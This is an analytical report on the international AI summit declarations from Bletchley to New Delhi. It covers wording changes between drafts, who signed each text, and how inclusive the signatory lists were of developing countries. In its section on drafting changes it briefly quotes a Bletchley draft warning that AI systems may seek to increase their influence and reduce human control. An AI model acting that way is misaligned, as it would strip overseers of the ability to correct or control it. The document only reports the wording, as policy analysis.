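India organised its preparations around seven working groups, and the declaration has a section on each group's subject. The Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* (2025) invited governments and international organisations to the first meeting of the group on access to AI resources, on 6 November 2025. The online meeting began at noon GMT, within working hours across Africa, and 55 of its 90 minutes were for open discussion. Governments could send written comments until 13 November.

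This was a much easier way to take part than attending Bletchley, since it required no visa, flight or embassy. But it is unknown which governments received the invitation, attended or sent comments. The working group also came before the declaration. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) records that the European Commission told member states only in mid-January 2026 that it intended to enter discussions on a text. A revised draft was ready by 10 February, so the negotiation may have taken less than a month, at least for the EU.

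### What changed between draft and final text

Britain toned down the Bletchley draft but kept its main warning. It changed the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models in the October version to their "most significant capabilities" in the final text. The draft also warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The published version uses vaguer language that is easier for governments to endorse, referring to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

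Several smaller edits also softened the wording. Developers' "potentially dangerous" capabilities became "potentially harmful", and "dangerous" does not appear in the final declaration. AI "must be" safe and responsible became "should be". But "catastrophic" remained, though it was the most alarming word in the draft and the one in Bloomberg's headline.

One sentence on governance in the Paris AI Action Summit statement changed late. The copy that the Council sent to EU delegations on 7 February reads "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the published text, the signatories instead "take notes of efforts and discussions" in other international bodies. This is a weaker claim about the summit's work, since a mapping would have been joint work.

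The order of these versions is puzzling because Transformer's leaked draft, dated 30 January, already had the later wording. France may have circulated two versions at once, or the Council may have been working from an older one. Either way, EU governments had probably approved a sentence that is not in the published statement, so the text was slightly less settled before the summit than it appears from the Council's papers.

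The French presidency's first published version of the AI Action Summit statement also had two footnotes missing from the Council's copy. One named the founding members of the public-interest AI platform. The other tied the phrase "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that began in the early 2000s. Qualifications like the second footnote usually come from a particular government, but there is no record of which government asked for this one.

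The New Delhi text hardly changed in its last eleven days. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the draft of 10 February, and its *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) contains the version put to EU governments three days later. Both versions have the same substance as the final declaration. India corrected some English, filled in the list of countries, and removed a blank for the number of participating countries. Removing the blank let the list grow without making the text wrong.

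Any real bargaining therefore took place before 10 February. DGA Group reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and that "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's speech, is missing from the final text. The draft of 10 February already used the new name and omitted "inclusivity". DGA Group suggests that India softened some passages under outside pressure, but does not say whose. It also says that the EU reportedly withheld support for some of the summit's projects because they duplicated the UN's work. A government can withhold support for a project and still sign a declaration that only takes note of it.

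### Proposals from developing countries

India appears to be the only developing country with a documented proposal on the substance of any of the four texts, and it made that proposal as host. In a discussion paper attached to its November circular, India suggested that computing power, datasets and models could become "shared global Public Goods", meaning resources open to everyone, and asked how countries could pool and share AI infrastructure.

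The declaration contains neither idea and instead takes note of a voluntary charter. India, the host, therefore began with a more ambitious idea than the one it finally asked other governments to endorse. This does not prove that India wrote the stronger language into a draft declaration and then lost it, because a discussion paper is only a starting point.

No public record shows Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia or the African Union proposing wording for any of the declarations, though there are hints that some of them did. The Paris statement acknowledges the African Union's AI strategy. An African official may have asked for that, or a French one may have added it as a courtesy. The footnote on founding members lists Kenya, which shows that Kenya joined a project but not that it helped write the statement.

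The statement's support for a UN dialogue fits what Brazil's foreign minister said on his panel in Paris, but he spoke on 10 February, when the text was nearly final. Brazilian diplomats may well have made the same argument during the drafting.

Nobody seems to have said who asked for the other passages that matter to developing countries, including Bletchley's sentence on capacity building, Seoul's on linguistic diversity in testing and New Delhi's on affordable access to AI resources. Milligan and Deutsch quoted only parts of the Bletchley draft, so it is unclear whether the sentence on capacity building was there from the start.

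This gap is partly due to record-keeping. The EU has to consult 27 governments and files the paperwork, some of which the Austrian parliament also lists. The same article on the Bletchley draft reports that the European Commission wanted a process for international cooperation on frontier safety, and wanted any agreed approach to fit EU legislation. If Kenya had emailed a comment to London, it would have left no such paper trail. It is therefore unknown what part developing countries played in the drafting, while the part European governments played is documented.

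### Did weaker wording win more signatures?

The texts became softer while the lists of signatories became longer. One possible explanation is that the hosts gained support by asking for less. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, made a similar argument after the New Delhi summit. She told AFP that such wide endorsement, especially from the United States, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public.

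The American case supports her. The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi a year later. Before the Paris summit, Transformer had doubted that the Trump administration would accept a text focused on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability". The New Delhi Declaration contains none of those words or their adjective forms. Brookings reads the American signature as a sign that the administration may be open to voluntary cooperation, though it still rejects binding international rules. India plausibly chose its words with Washington in mind, although no document shows this.

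There is much less evidence for developing countries. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all endorsed the 2023 declaration, which used the word "catastrophic", so strong language about risk did not deter them. They had little reason to object, because the duties in that text fell mainly on companies in other countries. Even much weaker wording about frontier models might not make a declaration easier for Nigeria to sign.

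Bletchley also invited too few governments for its declaration to collect many signatures. No host has offered a similar text to a hundred governments. The closest test is New Zealand, which joined the declaration almost a year late with the wording unchanged, but one rich country is weak evidence of whether many others would sign.

The Paris summit also fits the theory poorly. Its statement asked for less on frontier risk than Seoul's, yet neither the United States nor Britain signed it. Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that "this weakness led countries not to sign", according to Euronews (2025). Britain's explanation is partly consistent with his, since its spokesperson complained of too little "practical clarity on global governance", according to Taipei Times (2025).

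Tegmark's account does not fit the United States, which had warned that regulation could hold back innovation. It is not fully convincing for Britain either, because the British government endorsed the New Delhi text, which offers even less clarity on global governance.

In New Delhi, the last signatures did not depend on further concessions. On 20 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 had signed and that he was "just trying to maximize the number", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). India published the text a day late, with 86 countries listed and no substantive change since 10 February. The late additions came from extra time and perhaps some persuasion, which the already undemanding wording must have made easier.

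The rival explanation is that the declarations came to address subjects more governments care about. Singh (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says the New Delhi summit established development and the spread of AI as legitimate purposes for global cooperation, rather than concerns to take up after safety. Brookings similarly links the change of subject to how widely countries want to benefit from AI and fear being shut out. A government with no AI laboratory, patchy electricity and millions of people looking for work has obvious reasons to prefer a text on access, energy and skills to one on model thresholds.

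This better explains why developing countries would want to sign, but it doesn't explain how the passages on access changed. If hosts had simply turned to poorer countries' priorities, the promises on those subjects should have become firmer. They did from Bletchley to Paris, where the signatories spoke of an urgent need to assist developing countries, but in New Delhi the signatories only took note of a charter.

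The lists probably grew mainly because hosts invited more countries. The change of subject probably also gave developing countries a reason to accept. Weaker wording seems to have mattered most for the United States, and perhaps for other rich countries that might otherwise have been asked for money or technology. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was less critical of the result than Kak. He told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that governments should build binding commitments on them.

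None of the four declarations contained a firm promise on access, such as a stated amount of computing time for poorer countries. A host could test the two explanations by including such a promise and seeing which rich governments still signed.

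## Who signed each declaration, and who stopped signing

Eight of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration were developing countries, as were eight of the 27 that signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. In Paris, 15 of the 58 signatories were developing countries, and in New Delhi, 35 of the 90 were. Many signed more than once, so the four lists together contain only 40 of the 105 developing countries.

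The first two columns below follow the UK government's releases of 1 November 2023 and 22 May 2024. The Paris column uses the list the French president's office published in its *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). The New Delhi column uses the copy of the AI Impact Summit declaration on the Indian foreign ministry's website. The table marks the four countries whose signatory status differs in a longer Paris list.

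| Region | Country | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Botswana | – | – | – | Yes |
| Africa | Côte d'Ivoire | – | – | Longer list only | – |
| Africa | Djibouti | – | – | Yes | – |
| Africa | Egypt | – | – | Longer list only | Yes |
| Africa | Ethiopia | – | – | – | Yes |
| Africa | Gambia | – | – | – | Yes |
| Africa | Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Africa | Mauritius | – | – | – | Yes |
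| Africa | Morocco | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Africa | Mozambique | – | – | – | Yes |
| Africa | Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Africa | Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Africa | Senegal | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Africa | Seychelles | – | – | – | Yes |
| Africa | South Africa | – | – | Yes, but not on the longer list | – |
| Africa | Tanzania | – | – | – | Yes |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Bolivia | – | – | – | Yes |
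| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Colombia | – | – | Longer list only | Yes |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Costa Rica | – | – | – | Yes |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Cuba | – | – | – | Yes |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Guatemala | – | – | – | Yes |
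| Latin America and the Caribbean | Guyana | – | – | – | Yes |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Mexico | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Paraguay | – | – | – | Yes |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Peru | – | – | – | Yes |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Suriname | – | – | – | Yes |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Trinidad and Tobago | – | – | – | Yes |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Uruguay | – | – | Yes | – |
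| South Asia | Bangladesh | – | – | – | Yes |
| South Asia | Bhutan | – | – | – | Yes |
| South Asia | India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Asia | Maldives | – | – | – | Yes |
| South Asia | Nepal | – | – | – | Yes |
| South Asia | Sri Lanka | – | – | – | Yes |
| Southeast Asia | Cambodia | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Southeast Asia | Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Southeast Asia | Myanmar | – | – | – | Yes |
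| Southeast Asia | Philippines | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Southeast Asia | Thailand | – | – | Yes | – |
| Reported separately | Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apart from Singapore, only Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda signed all four declarations. India was almost certain to sign at the two summits it helped to run, so the other four countries' signatures are better evidence of steady support. They don't show steady attendance, since only Rwanda of the four is on the British list of participants at Seoul.

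Of the eight developing countries that signed at Bletchley, Brazil and the Philippines each missed one declaration and signed again later. Nigeria signed the first three declarations but not the fourth. Djibouti, South Africa, Thailand and Uruguay have signed only in Paris. Another 24 countries signed for the first time in New Delhi, and there has been no declaration since.

### Why the published totals differ

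The Bletchley declaration has 28 or 29 signatories, depending on whether the European Union is counted. Seoul's total is less clear because the summit produced two texts. In its comparison of the summits, CSIS counts 29 signatories for Bletchley, 11 for Seoul and 61 for Paris. The Seoul figure covers only the leaders' declaration, so support appears to collapse in 2024 and then recover. The Seoul ministers' statement had the support of 27 countries and the EU, almost as many as the Bletchley declaration.

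Reported counts of the Paris signatories range from 58 to 73. The first version of the AI Action Summit statement, dated 11 February 2025, has 73 numbered entries. Fifteen are organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The other 58 entries cover 57 countries because Estonia appears twice. Cambodia is missing from this version.

The Élysée then issued a corrected list that added Cambodia and removed a duplicate entry for Estonia. The number of country entries stayed the same, so a press report of 58 countries, such as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), could be based on either list. The corrected list keeps only two organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission. The English text of the AI Action Summit statement on the Canadian prime minister's website has the same 60 entries.

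Those 60 entries probably explain why New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* refers to 60 countries. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a figure of 64 signatories, which is harder to explain. It matches the first list if one counts Estonia twice and stops after the sixth organisation, the Council of Europe, but that may be a coincidence.

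The African Union Commission's signature does not add any African countries to the count. The Commission is the union's permanent secretariat. On the first list, the European Commission's entry has the words "and the 27 member states" after it, and the African Union Commission's has nothing of the kind. (All 27 EU members were on the list individually anyway.)

A third version of the Paris list, on the Icelandic government's website, has 61 countries. It adds Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire and Egypt, among others, and lacks South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Vatican. This total is probably later than the Élysée's 58. The Élysée told reporters on the day the summit closed that more countries might sign in the following hours, according to Reuters journalists Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill. The next day, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed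 the number 61 to an Élysée statement. The environmental website Climate Action also counted 61 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission.

A later total does not prove that every name on the longer list is correct, but the additions from the four regions are plausible. Côte d'Ivoire had a delegation in Paris. Business Today Egypt's *MCITMin affirms commitment to global AI governance* (2025) reported on 10 February, the summit's first day, that Egypt's communications minister, Amr Talaat, took part in a ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI. If that meeting took place alongside the summit, as the date suggests, Egypt had a minister there who could approve the text.

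The three missing names, South Africa, the Vatican and the Emirates, are harder to explain. After the summit, the law firm Pinsent Masons and New America still named South Africa as a signatory, and HCAMag named the Vatican. Pope Francis had sent the summit a letter calling it a "praiseworthy initiative" (Francis (2025), in *Message of the Holy Father Francis*), but this doesn't show that the Vatican signed. There is less evidence about the Emirates. The state news agency's report, published in Aletihad as *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025), names China, France and India among the signatories but not the Emirates.

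A copying error seems more likely than a withdrawal, because South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Vatican have little in common and it would be odd for all three to pull out within a day or so of signing. If so, neither list is complete, and the true total is higher than 61.

The counts here use the Élysée's list because it is the host's document. The longer list would raise the number of developing countries in Paris from 15 to at least 17 and would leave South Africa with no signature at any of the four summits.

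New Delhi's total changed simply because countries kept joining. The first list had 88 entries, including the EU and IFAD, a UN fund for farming in poor regions. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) already includes Bangladesh, the first country to join after that list. Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February. The foreign ministry's list adds Colombia, bringing the total to 92.

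| List | Countries | Organisations | Countries from the four regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, first version | 57 | 15 | 14 |
| Paris, Élysée's corrected version | 58 | 2 | 15 |
| Paris, longer version | 61 | 2 | At least 17 |
| New Delhi, first version | 86 | 2 | 31 |
| New Delhi, Belgrade embassy's copy | 87 | 2 | 32 |
| New Delhi, as reported on 24 February | 89 | 2 | 34 |
| New Delhi, foreign ministry's version | 90 | 2 | 35 |

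All four late additions to the New Delhi list were developing countries. The 24 February cut-off set out at the start would exclude Colombia, so the counts from here on use the foreign ministry's list instead. It is unclear when Colombia joined. Digital India published a notice headed "More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact", but it doesn't list the countries or the dates they joined.

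### What a documented refusal looks like

The United States and Britain signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul but not the one in Paris. At first neither government explained why, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, told Reuters that discussions were still going on and that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest.

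Britain's reasons for not signing included its complaint about global governance. A spokesperson also said that the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to HCAMag. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris Statement is about as well documented as a refusal can be. Britain attended the summit and confirmed to reporters that it had not signed. It also said what was wrong with the text and what it had signed instead. There is still room to doubt its explanation, because a footnote limits the Statement to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits, and Britain had signed before despite that limit.

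The American refusal is well known but less well documented. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also said that American AI must stay free of ideological bias and attacked EU rules on privacy and online content, according to Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. These objections concern European regulation in general rather than any sentence in the statement.

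HCAMag reported that Washington had yet to say why it did not sign, and Pinsent Masons called the precise reasons unclear. The firm noted that parts of the text conflicted with the new administration's approach. Most accounts therefore infer the American reason from the speech Vance gave at the summit that day. This is a good inference because he represented a government whose position was well known.

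It would be much weaker for a country whose delegate nobody has identified. Four other countries that signed in Seoul are missing from the Élysée's list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Headlines such as Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) mention only the two refusals.

### Other ways to be missing from a list

Refusal is only one explanation for a missing signature, and the summits provide examples of several others.

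A government may simply not have been there, like New Zealand at Bletchley, although absence alone does not prevent it from signing.

Approval at home may also come too late for a country to sign on time. Even in the well-staffed EU, the Council had to extend its written procedure for Paris twice, although member states had already commented on drafts. A small ministry that first saw the text at that stage could easily have needed another week. The four countries that joined the New Delhi Declaration late may have been in this position.

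Hosts also make mistakes. France left Cambodia off its first list of Paris signatories, which would have led readers to conclude that Cambodia had declined to sign. France seems to have compiled the list in a hurry. Four days before the summit closed, the AI Action Summit text that EU governments received still had "XX" in place of the number of participating countries.

Finally, a government can object without saying so. China may have done this in Seoul, where it attended but did not sign, and the British release gave no reason. China later signed in both Paris and New Delhi.

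Attending without signing is common. If the Australian government's figure for Paris refers to governments, around 30 attended but did not sign. They probably include Barbados, whose technology minister, Marsha Caddle, gave the keynote address at an official side event, according to New America. Ghana and Togo also attended without signing. The gap was similar in New Delhi, where about 118 countries took part and 90 signed. India had announced visits by presidents, prime ministers or vice-presidents from seven developing countries, and all seven of those countries signed.

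### The gaps, country by country

Seven developing countries signed at least one declaration and then did not sign a later one. Argentina and Pakistan have signed none, which is also worth examining because both countries are large.

| Country | Declaration missed | Signed before | Signed after | Was the government at the summit it missed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Seoul | Bletchley | Paris, New Delhi | Very likely not |
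| Philippines | Paris | Bletchley, Seoul | New Delhi | Not established |
| Djibouti | New Delhi | Paris | – | Not established |
| Nigeria | New Delhi | Bletchley, Seoul, Paris | – | Not established |
| South Africa | New Delhi | Paris (disputed) | – | Not established |
| Thailand | New Delhi | Paris | – | Not established |
| Uruguay | New Delhi | Paris | – | Not established |
| Argentina | All four | – | – | Not on the Bletchley or Seoul lists; Paris and New Delhi not established |
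| Pakistan | All four | – | – | Not on the Bletchley or Seoul lists; Paris and New Delhi not established |

None of the summit lists gives a reason for a missing name.

#### Brazil at Seoul

Brazil very likely did not attend, since it appears in neither the British list of participants nor the UK government's closing release.

Brazil's absence does not fully explain why it did not sign, because five other developing countries endorsed the statement without being on the list of participants. Brazil could presumably have done the same. It may have received the text too late, disliked it, or seen no point in endorsing the result of a meeting it had skipped. Britain may also have left Brazil off the list of signatories by mistake.

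Brazil may have objected to the subject of the Seoul statement, which went further than Bletchley by planning thresholds for severe risk. That would be a little surprising, because Brazil had accepted Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm six months earlier. China and Ireland also signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, though the EU's signature covered Ireland.

#### The Philippines at Paris

The Philippines sent a minister to Seoul but was not on the list of Paris signatories nine months later. No Philippine delegate in Paris has been identified. The country signed in New Delhi the following year.

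France may have omitted the Philippines by mistake, as it did another Southeast Asian country on the first list. But the Philippines is also missing from the corrected list, so France would have had to miss it twice. Alternatively, the government may have been absent, been slow to approve the text, or objected to part of it. Its signature in New Delhi does not help decide between these explanations, because the two texts differ enough that a government could sincerely reject one and accept the other.

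#### Five countries at New Delhi

Seven countries signed in Paris but not in New Delhi: Djibouti, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay, Monaco and the Vatican. Every Paris signatory outside the four regions signed again except Monaco and the Vatican.

Nigeria is the most striking of the five cases because it had signed three declarations in a row, sent its digital economy minister to two of the summits and helped to found the public-interest AI partnership in Paris. India did not expect the leaders of any of the five countries to attend, but they may have sent ministers or officials who were not named.

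In April 2025, two months after Paris, all three African countries signed a continental declaration in Kigali, Rwanda, which rules out a general reluctance to sign texts about AI. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 African countries as signatories, all except Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Tanzania later signed the New Delhi declaration, which Nigeria and South Africa did not, so one missing signature is weak evidence of a country's willingness to sign such texts.

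South Africa's record also depends on which list of Paris signatories is right. It signed once and then stopped according to the Élysée's list, but never signed according to the longer one.

Thailand had a particular interest in the Paris text, whose signatories said they looked forward to a forum on AI ethics that Thailand was to host with UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency. The New Delhi text has nothing comparable. The mention may help to explain why Thailand signed in Paris, but most of the 90 signatories in New Delhi signed without one. Uruguay has no such link to either text. Two of its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur, Brazil and Paraguay, signed in New Delhi, so there was no regional boycott.

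Late approval is possible for all five. India kept its list open for at least three days after first publishing it, and a government that needed only a little more time could have joined then, if it knew that it could. Others may have needed longer or lost interest after the summit. The text is undemanding, but a government that cared about human rights or the UN's role in governing AI could have objected that it mentions neither. India may also have made a clerical error. The foreign ministry's list puts Colombia and Costa Rica after Croatia, out of alphabetical order, which suggests that somebody edited it by hand.

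#### Argentina and Pakistan

Argentina is one of six G20 members in the four regions. The other five (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa) have each signed at least once, if the Élysée's list is correct about South Africa.

Pakistan is the most populous country that has never signed any of the declarations. Six of South Asia's eight countries signed in New Delhi, all except Pakistan and Afghanistan. Pakistan's rivalry with India may explain why it did not sign there, but it is a weaker explanation for Paris, where France did most of the organising and drafting.

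The first two summits had short guest lists, so neither country's missing signature needs special explanation. Most of the world was welcome in Paris and New Delhi, where each country may have been absent, late, opposed to the text or left off the list by mistake.

### The countries on no list

Sixty-five of the 105 countries are on none of the four lists used here.

| Region | Countries that have signed no declaration | Number |
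|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Angola, Benin, Burkina Faso, Burundi, Cabo Verde, Cameroon, Central African Republic, Chad, Comoros, Côte d'Ivoire (on the longer Paris list), Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Eswatini, Gabon, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Lesotho, Liberia, Libya, Madagascar, Malawi, Mali, Mauritania, Namibia, Niger, Republic of the Congo, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Togo, Tunisia, Uganda, Zambia, Zimbabwe | 39 |
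| Latin America and the Caribbean | Antigua and Barbuda, Argentina, Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Dominica, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Grenada, Haiti, Honduras, Jamaica, Nicaragua, Panama, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Venezuela | 19 |
| South Asia | Afghanistan, Pakistan | 2 |
| Southeast Asia | Brunei, Laos, Malaysia, Timor-Leste, Vietnam | 5 |

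Most of these countries have probably had only two real chances to sign, in 2025 and 2026. The list includes governments with no known contact with the summits and a few that took part. Ghana attended the Paris and New Delhi summits and signed the Kigali declaration in between. It has attended more of these summits than several of the countries that signed.

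## What the counts show about inclusion

Forty of the 105 developing countries are on at least one of the four signature lists. Counting Côte d'Ivoire, which appears only on the longer Paris list, would make 41. Whether that amounts to inclusion depends largely on the denominator, and the usual choices give different answers, especially for Paris.

The table uses the hosts' lists. The population rows use rounded UN estimates for 2025. "Other UN members" are the 88 members, including Singapore, outside the four regions.

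| Measure | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing-country signatories | 8 | 8 | 15 | 35 |
| Share of all signatory countries | 29% | 30% | 26% | 39% |
| Coverage: Africa (54) | 3 (6%) | 3 (6%) | 7 (13%) | 12 (22%) |
| Coverage: Latin America and the Caribbean (33) | 2 (6%) | 2 (6%) | 4 (12%) | 13 (39%) |
| Coverage: South Asia (8) | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) | 6 (75%) |
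| Coverage: Southeast Asia (10) | 2 (20%) | 2 (20%) | 3 (30%) | 4 (40%) |
| Coverage: all four regions (105) | 8% | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| Coverage: other UN members (88) | 23% | 22% | 48% | 63% |
| Retention from the summit before | – | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 10 of 15 |
| Population covered, with India | 49% | 48% | 54% | 65% |
| Population covered, without India | 28% | 25% | 34% | 50% |

### Share and regional coverage

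Developing countries made up 35 of the 90 signatories at New Delhi, or 39%, their highest share at any of the summits. They were still under-represented, since the 105 developing countries make up 54% of the UN's 193 members.

Paris had almost twice as many developing-country signatories as Seoul, yet their share fell from 30% to 26%. The number of other signatories grew faster, from 19 to 43, mainly because the number of EU members signing rose from 5 to 27. CSIS called the Paris declaration the most inclusive of the first three, which is true of the number of countries but not of the developing countries' share.

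The developing countries' share of signatures rises when rich countries don't sign, even though this doesn't make a summit more inclusive. If Britain and the United States had signed in Paris, the share would have been lower, at 25%.

Regional coverage, the share of a region's countries that signed, avoids this problem because signatories outside the region don't affect it. In New Delhi, 13 of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean signed, or 39%. No region's coverage fell from one summit to the next.

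The regional percentages are hard to compare because the regions differ in size, and they hide differences within regions. One more signature would raise South Asia's share by 12.5 percentage points and Africa's by less than two. In the Latin American figure, 9 of the 17 mainland countries from Mexico to Argentina (excluding Belize, Guyana and Suriname) signed in New Delhi, but only 4 of the 16 Caribbean countries did. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) treat Caribbean and Pacific island states as a separate type when comparing countries' capacity to take part in AI governance. The signatures give some support for doing so.

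At Bletchley, a UN member outside the four regions was three times as likely to sign as one inside them. In Paris the ratio was slightly higher, and in New Delhi it dropped to just under two. Measured in percentage points, though, the gap was about twice as wide in New Delhi as at Bletchley (29 points against 15). A host could therefore accurately say that the gap had narrowed or widened between those two summits, depending on the measure it chose.

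### Retention

Ten of the 15 developing countries that signed in Paris (67%) signed again in New Delhi, down from 88% retention at each of the two earlier transitions between summits.

The early figures look better than they are. Seoul's hosts worked from nearly the same guest list as Bletchley's, so it was largely to be expected that seven of eight governments would sign again. Velasco and colleagues (2025) wrote that Seoul had "the same 28 participants" as Bletchley, which would put retention at 100%, but Brazil, China and Ireland dropped off the signature list and Mexico and New Zealand joined it.

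The same calculation for countries outside the four regions is a useful check:

| Step | Developing countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | 7 of 8 (88%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Seoul to Paris | 7 of 8 (88%) | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| Paris to New Delhi | 10 of 15 (67%) | 41 of 43 (95%) |

Developing countries signed more consistently than other countries in Paris, where Britain, the United States, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye did not sign. They signed much less consistently in New Delhi. With numbers this small, one or two clerical errors would change the percentages noticeably, but the gap between 67% and 95% is too wide for such errors to explain fully.

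Retention also does not account for countries that return. Brazil counts as a loss after Bletchley although it signed the last two declarations. Of the eight developing countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Nigeria also signed at New Delhi.

### Population covered

The population measure is the share of people in the 105 developing countries, about 4.9 billion in total, who live in a signatory country. For New Delhi, that is about 3.18 billion people, or 65%.

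India alone accounts for 1.46 billion of those people, and it has signed every time. Without India, the New Delhi signatories covered 1.71 billion of 3.43 billion people, or 50%. This figure is more informative because including India keeps the share fairly high even when few other countries sign. At Bletchley, eight countries covered half of the people in the four regions, but with India excluded, the other seven covered only 28% of the remaining population.

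Between Paris and New Delhi, the 24 first-time signatories and the Philippines added about 910 million people to the total population covered. The five countries that signed in Paris but not in New Delhi removed about 380 million, some 240 million of them in Nigeria.

The population total measures how many people live under signatory governments, but not whether anyone represented them. Myanmar's signature, for example, adds about 55 million people to the total, regardless of what they think of the government that signed.

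### What the longer Paris list would change

| Measure | Élysée's list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Share of signatories in Paris | 15 of 58 (26%) | At least 17 of 61 (28%) |
| African signatories in Paris | 7 | 8 |
| Latin American and Caribbean signatories in Paris | 4 | 5 |
| Retention from Paris to New Delhi | 10 of 15 (67%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Population covered in Paris, without India | 34% | 38% |
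| First-time signatories in New Delhi | 24 | 22 |

Retention rises slightly because the longer list adds Colombia and Egypt, which signed again in New Delhi, and leaves out South Africa, which did not. Of the 17 developing countries on the longer list, 12 signed again and five did not: Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, Nigeria, Thailand and Uruguay. The longer list makes Paris look a little better overall, but with either list the number of developing countries roughly doubled, their share stayed below Seoul's, and retention fell at the next summit.

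### Did signatures follow the host's diplomacy?

Countries may sign partly because of their ties to the host. If this effect is strong, South Asia's increase from one signatory to six is evidence about India's foreign policy and only weak evidence about interest in AI governance.

One way to test this explanation is to compare signing rates inside and outside a group with ties to the host. The last row of the table gives the same kind of comparison for a rival explanation.

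| Group | Declaration | Signed, inside the group | Signed, outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking African countries | Paris | 4 of 26 (15%) | 3 of 28 other African countries (11%) |
| Countries with close ties to India that had never signed | New Delhi | 11 of 14 (79%) | 13 of 75 other countries that had never signed (17%) |
| African members of the Commonwealth | New Delhi | 8 of 21 (38%) | 4 of 33 other African countries (12%) |
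| African countries with a national AI strategy or draft policy | New Delhi | 6 of 13 (46%) | 6 of 41 other African countries (15%) |

France is the weaker case. "French-speaking" here means that French is an official language, was one until recently, or is widely used in public. Djibouti, Morocco, Rwanda and Senegal signed in Paris, but Rwanda had signed twice before. The longer list adds Côte d'Ivoire, which makes five of 26, still a small effect. Most of French-speaking Africa, including Benin, Cameroon, Gabon and Tunisia, has never signed.

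French diplomacy seems to have increased attendance more than signatures. Six of the ten African countries known to have had delegations in Paris were French-speaking, but three of the six (Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritius and Togo) are not on the Élysée's list of signatories. Of the French-speaking newcomers that did sign, Morocco and Senegal signed again in New Delhi, as did Cambodia, a former French protectorate. Only Djibouti, which did not sign in New Delhi, fits the idea of a country that signed because of France and then lost interest.

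India's case is much stronger. The 14 countries with close ties are:

- its neighbours by land and sea: Bangladesh, Bhutan, Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka
- the other island states of the Indian Ocean: Comoros, Madagascar, Mauritius and Seychelles
- Guyana, Suriname and Trinidad and Tobago, where at least a quarter of the population has Indian ancestry.

All but Pakistan, Comoros and Madagascar signed. Their connection to India appears to explain why. Being a small island does not explain it, since many small island states, including Barbados, Jamaica, Cabo Verde and Timor-Leste, did not sign.

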